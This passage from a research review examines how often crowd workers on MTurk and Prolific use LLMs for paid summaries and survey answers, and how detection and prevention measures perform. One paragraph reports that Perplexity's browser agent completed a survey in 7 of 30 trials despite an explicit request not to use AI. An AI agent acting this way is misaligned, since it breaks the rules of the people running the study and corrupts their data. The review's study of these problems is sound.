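Three weeks later the team ran a larger experiment with 720 Prolific workers. One group of about 80 did the same task with no restrictions, and their estimated LLM use, calculated with the averaging method, was 27.6%, down from 35.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so actual use may not have changed, but the estimate fell by more than seven points even though the task, platform and method were the same.

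Two other measures gave less than 28% for the same group, so the figure also depends on how use is defined. When the researchers asked these workers afterwards, 15.8% said they had used AI tools. Only 10.9% met either of two strict criteria, which the team designed to flag few people but almost never wrongly. One criterion was pasted text ending in four blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when users selected its answers in a certain way. The other was finishing faster than somebody who reads 400 words a minute and types 80.

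Admissions are probably the least trustworthy of these measures. Across the whole experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers flagged under the strict criteria admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that they would not lose pay or standing on Prolific for admitting it.

### What reduces LLM use

The main purpose of the larger experiment was to test ways of preventing LLM use. The researchers assigned workers at random to nine groups, combining three versions of the instructions with three versions of the page. An indirect request asked workers to summarise the abstract in their own words. A direct request told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. On some pages the abstract appeared as an image, and on others a script disabled copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates were as follows:

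| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated use by about two fifths. The indirect request had no clear effect of its own. Some of the remaining 16% may be false positives, since the classifier had labelled 9% of summaries synthetic in the earlier Prolific study even where workers hadn't copied and pasted. If so, the measures reduced use by more than the table suggests.

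Admissions alone greatly overstate the effect of the direct request. Without any obstacle, it reduced the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The researchers warn that workers who have just read that they must not use ChatGPT have a good reason to deny using it. They also point out that disabling copy-paste removes one of the best clues for detecting LLM use.

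The image obstacle soon lost much of its force. In September 2023, two months after the experiment, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to accept images.

Disabling copy-paste had less encouraging results in 2025, at least on MTurk. *A Penny for Your Prompts* tried it there in a survey of 51 workers about drones and privacy. Nearly 30% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. In addition, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that some workers had switched off or altered the script. The researchers estimated that at least 27.5% of workers may have used an LLM anyway.

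They tested a direct request not to use AI only on Prolific, where suspected use fell from four participants in 50 to none, too small a change to rule out chance. They recommend making the request anyway, partly because some AI agents can operate a web browser and complete a survey on their own. In trials they ran in February 2026, when the survey included this request, Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent finished the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. Google's Gemini agent refused with or without the request.

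### Sameness and quality

The case for preventing LLM use depends largely on the claim that LLM text is too uniform to replace human text. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* tested this by comparing pairs of summaries of the same abstract and measuring the longest sequence of words that appeared in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was 45.6% for summaries labelled synthetic and 27.1% for those labelled human.

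This result is partly circular, because a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's style will select summaries that resemble ChatGPT's and therefore each other. But studies that identified LLM text in other ways found the same thing. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared people's answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers the researchers generated using LLMs. The LLM answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. *A Penny for Your Prompts* identified suspected LLM users mainly by their copying and pasting, and found that their answers were also closer to each other in meaning than other participants' answers were.

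Uniform text isn't necessarily worse. The EPFL group had marked the key terms in each medical abstract that described the study's participants, treatment and outcomes. Summaries labelled synthetic kept 40.1% of these terms, and those labelled human kept 31.2%. The true gap may be larger, because copying from the abstract raises this percentage and the summaries labelled human contained more copied text.

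A buyer who wants informative summaries should therefore be pleased when workers use ChatGPT. But it would mislead a researcher repeating the 2019 telephone-game experiment, because the results would suggest that people preserve more information than they do. Preventing its use also has a drawback, since the direct request reduced the share of key terms that workers kept, perhaps because it made them wary of reusing the abstract's phrases.

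In surveys, the effect on quality is less consistent. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 67% of suspected LLM users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. Current chatbots answered it easily, so the suspected users had probably clicked through it themselves without reading. This counts against a prediction in the EPFL group's 2025 article that workers would soon use LLMs for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't doing so already.

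Participants flagged for suspected chatbot use in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* outperformed the rest by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. Better scores can still damage an experiment if they don't come from the participant. The paper's simulations suggest that undetected outsourcing at the level it found could shrink measured effects by 10% and require up to 30% more participants.

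### From summaries to survey answers

Open-ended survey questions are a good test of the guess that LLM use affects any text task that can be put in a prompt. A participant can easily paste one into ChatGPT, but doing so saves less work than it would for summarizing a medical abstract, because a short opinion is easy to write. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the median answer from people not suspected of using an LLM was 12 words.

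The best-known figure for surveys comes from Zhang, Xu and Alvero, who found that 34% of Prolific participants reported using LLMs for open-ended questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), a Stanford business school article about the research, reports that about two thirds of the roughly 800 participants had "never" used LLMs this way. The 34% are therefore people who had done so at least once, in any survey, which is not what the EPFL group's 33% measures.

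In the sample, 40% of participants had completed seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT in one survey out of a hundred counts towards the 34% as much as someone who used it in all of them. Fewer than 10% reported very frequent use, so the share of answers written with an LLM in a typical survey could have been far below a third.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* measured LLM use within a single survey, in July and August 2025. It counted participants as users if they copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using an LLM. The second criterion covers people who give a chatbot a screenshot, which doesn't require copying any text. By these criteria, 8% of 50 participants on Prolific had used an LLM, compared with 83.7% of 49 on MTurk.

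The researchers had no independent record of who had used an LLM, but the answers to an unrelated question support the flagging rules. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants did, and they more often chose a friend or relative.

The keystroke study in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate on Prolific with a much larger sample. Between May and July 2025, about 9% of 928 participants submitted text that they could not have typed on the page, despite measures to deter them. The researchers describe this as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding", which could include help from another person.

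*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* gives a much higher figure for Prolific, mentioning "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". In the paper's own case study, however, 45% is the share of pilot participants who copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, so it is at best an upper limit on LLM use.

Another approach is to compare participants' answers with LLM answers to the same questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) did this for seven surveys, scoring each response by its similarity to the closest LLM answer. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, so they show how closely purely human answers can resemble an LLM's. According to *A Penny for Your Prompts*, this method put the share of AI-generated answers at roughly 30% in the surveys conducted after ChatGPT's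 release.

The main estimates and what they count are:

| Source | Platform and date of data | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Classifier labels the summary synthetic | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Prolific, July 2023 | Classifier-based estimate for summaries | 33–35% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Prolific, 2024 or earlier | Participant reports ever using an LLM for open-ended answers | 34% |
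| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Keystrokes can't account for the answer | 9% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Copy-paste rules or admission | 8% |
| *A Penny for Your Prompts* | MTurk, July–August 2025 | Copy-paste rules or admission | 84% |

The task and the measure changed along with the date, so these figures don't establish that language model use fell on Prolific or rose on MTurk. In the 2023 experiment, the strict criteria gave a figure of 11% where the classifier estimated 28%, so a behavioural measure can give a low figure without any change in what workers do.

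Prolific also introduced a check for AI-written answers in May 2025, according to its *Authenticity checks* (2026). The check uses signs such as pasting and switching tabs. Some participants may have become more careful about how they used LLMs, or stopped using them.

### Platform, screening and design

People may use LLMs wherever they are paid to write text. The similar estimates from MTurk and Prolific in 2023 fit that view, as does researchers' experience. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 44 of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen LLM-written answers. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

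The other reading is that language model use depends mostly on whom a researcher recruits and what they ask for. The strongest evidence is the tenfold difference between Prolific and MTurk in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, which used the same survey and pay on both platforms and required all participants to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%.

The MTurk result may describe accounts better than people, because a few people may have been running several accounts each. About 41% of participants there had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while nobody on Prolific did. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in MTurk accounts. It also reports that researchers interviewed suspected bots by video and found they were people abroad, often with little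 English. Workers with little English would have an obvious use for an LLM in an English-language survey.

MTurk also had problems beyond LLMs. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, asked participants how far they agreed with contradictory statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". On Prolific and on Connect, a rival platform, people who agreed with one statement usually disagreed with its opposite. On MTurk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite too, for over 96% of the pairs. Recruiting only experienced workers with high approval rates didn't solve the problem. Participants only had to choose a level of agreement, so the finding points to careless answering rather than to ChatGPT.

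Cuskley and Sulik (2024) nevertheless place the responsibility on researchers. They compare MTurk to the classified section of a newspaper, where hiring the first people who reply is a bad way to recruit. They advise researchers to vet participants over several rounds or pay a service to do so, keep tasks short, and avoid burdensome open-ended questions. Citing the EPFL study, they add that researchers can limit AI use by tracking or blocking copy-paste. They make an exception for studies of how people write or summarise text, which they think probably belong in a laboratory. The summarising task that Veselovsky and colleagues borrowed from the 2019 experiment falls under this exception.

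The results from 2025 count against the strongest version of this argument, since the same researchers ran the same survey on two platforms and got very different data. But they had filtered MTurk workers only by location and past approvals, and Cuskley and Sulik had already warned that a high approval rate guarantees little. None of these studies measured LLM use among MTurk workers who had passed several rounds of vetting. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because a platform with few LLM users has usually done some of the vetting that a researcher on MTurk would have to do alone.

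Companies that sell vetted participants have an interest in this conclusion. CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* reports a test on its own platform, Connect, and says that LLM use was considerably lower than in other studies. The researchers detected AI-written work from only one person out of 100 among participants warned that it would be rejected. The company gives no rates for the groups without that warning, and concedes that its detection methods aren't foolproof. The post also mentions a preprint that put AI use "in survey research" at nearly 50%. That probably refers to the EPFL study, in which case the post takes the top of the study's range and applies it to a different task.

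Prolific has a similar stake in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents that looked for software completing surveys by itself. It flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't inspect, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses were also so poor that they looked like the work of scripted bots rather than LLMs.

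In a separate study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the rate was 6% on Prolific and about 40% on MTurk. Neither study measures what the EPFL researchers measured, because a person who pastes in a paragraph from ChatGPT is not an automated agent, but both support the view that the platform matters a great deal.

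Task design matters too, though there is less evidence for it. The direct request and the obstacles reduced LLM use within a single platform, Prolific. Zulkey reports that many of the LLM users in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey said they turned to AI when the instructions were unclear. But in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, the ten-minute version of a survey produced slightly less suspected use than the five-minute version. None of these studies gave comparable workers an easy and a hard writing task and measured LLM use on both in the same way, which a proper test of the EPFL researchers' guess would require.

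The evidence so far supports a weak form of the guess. Studies have found LLM use in survey answers as well as summaries, but the rates vary too much for 33–46% to be a general estimate for paid writing. The EPFL group expected its specific estimates to become outdated quickly as the tools and their users changed. Its Prolific study came only a month after the original, and none of these later studies repeated the summarisation task on MTurk.
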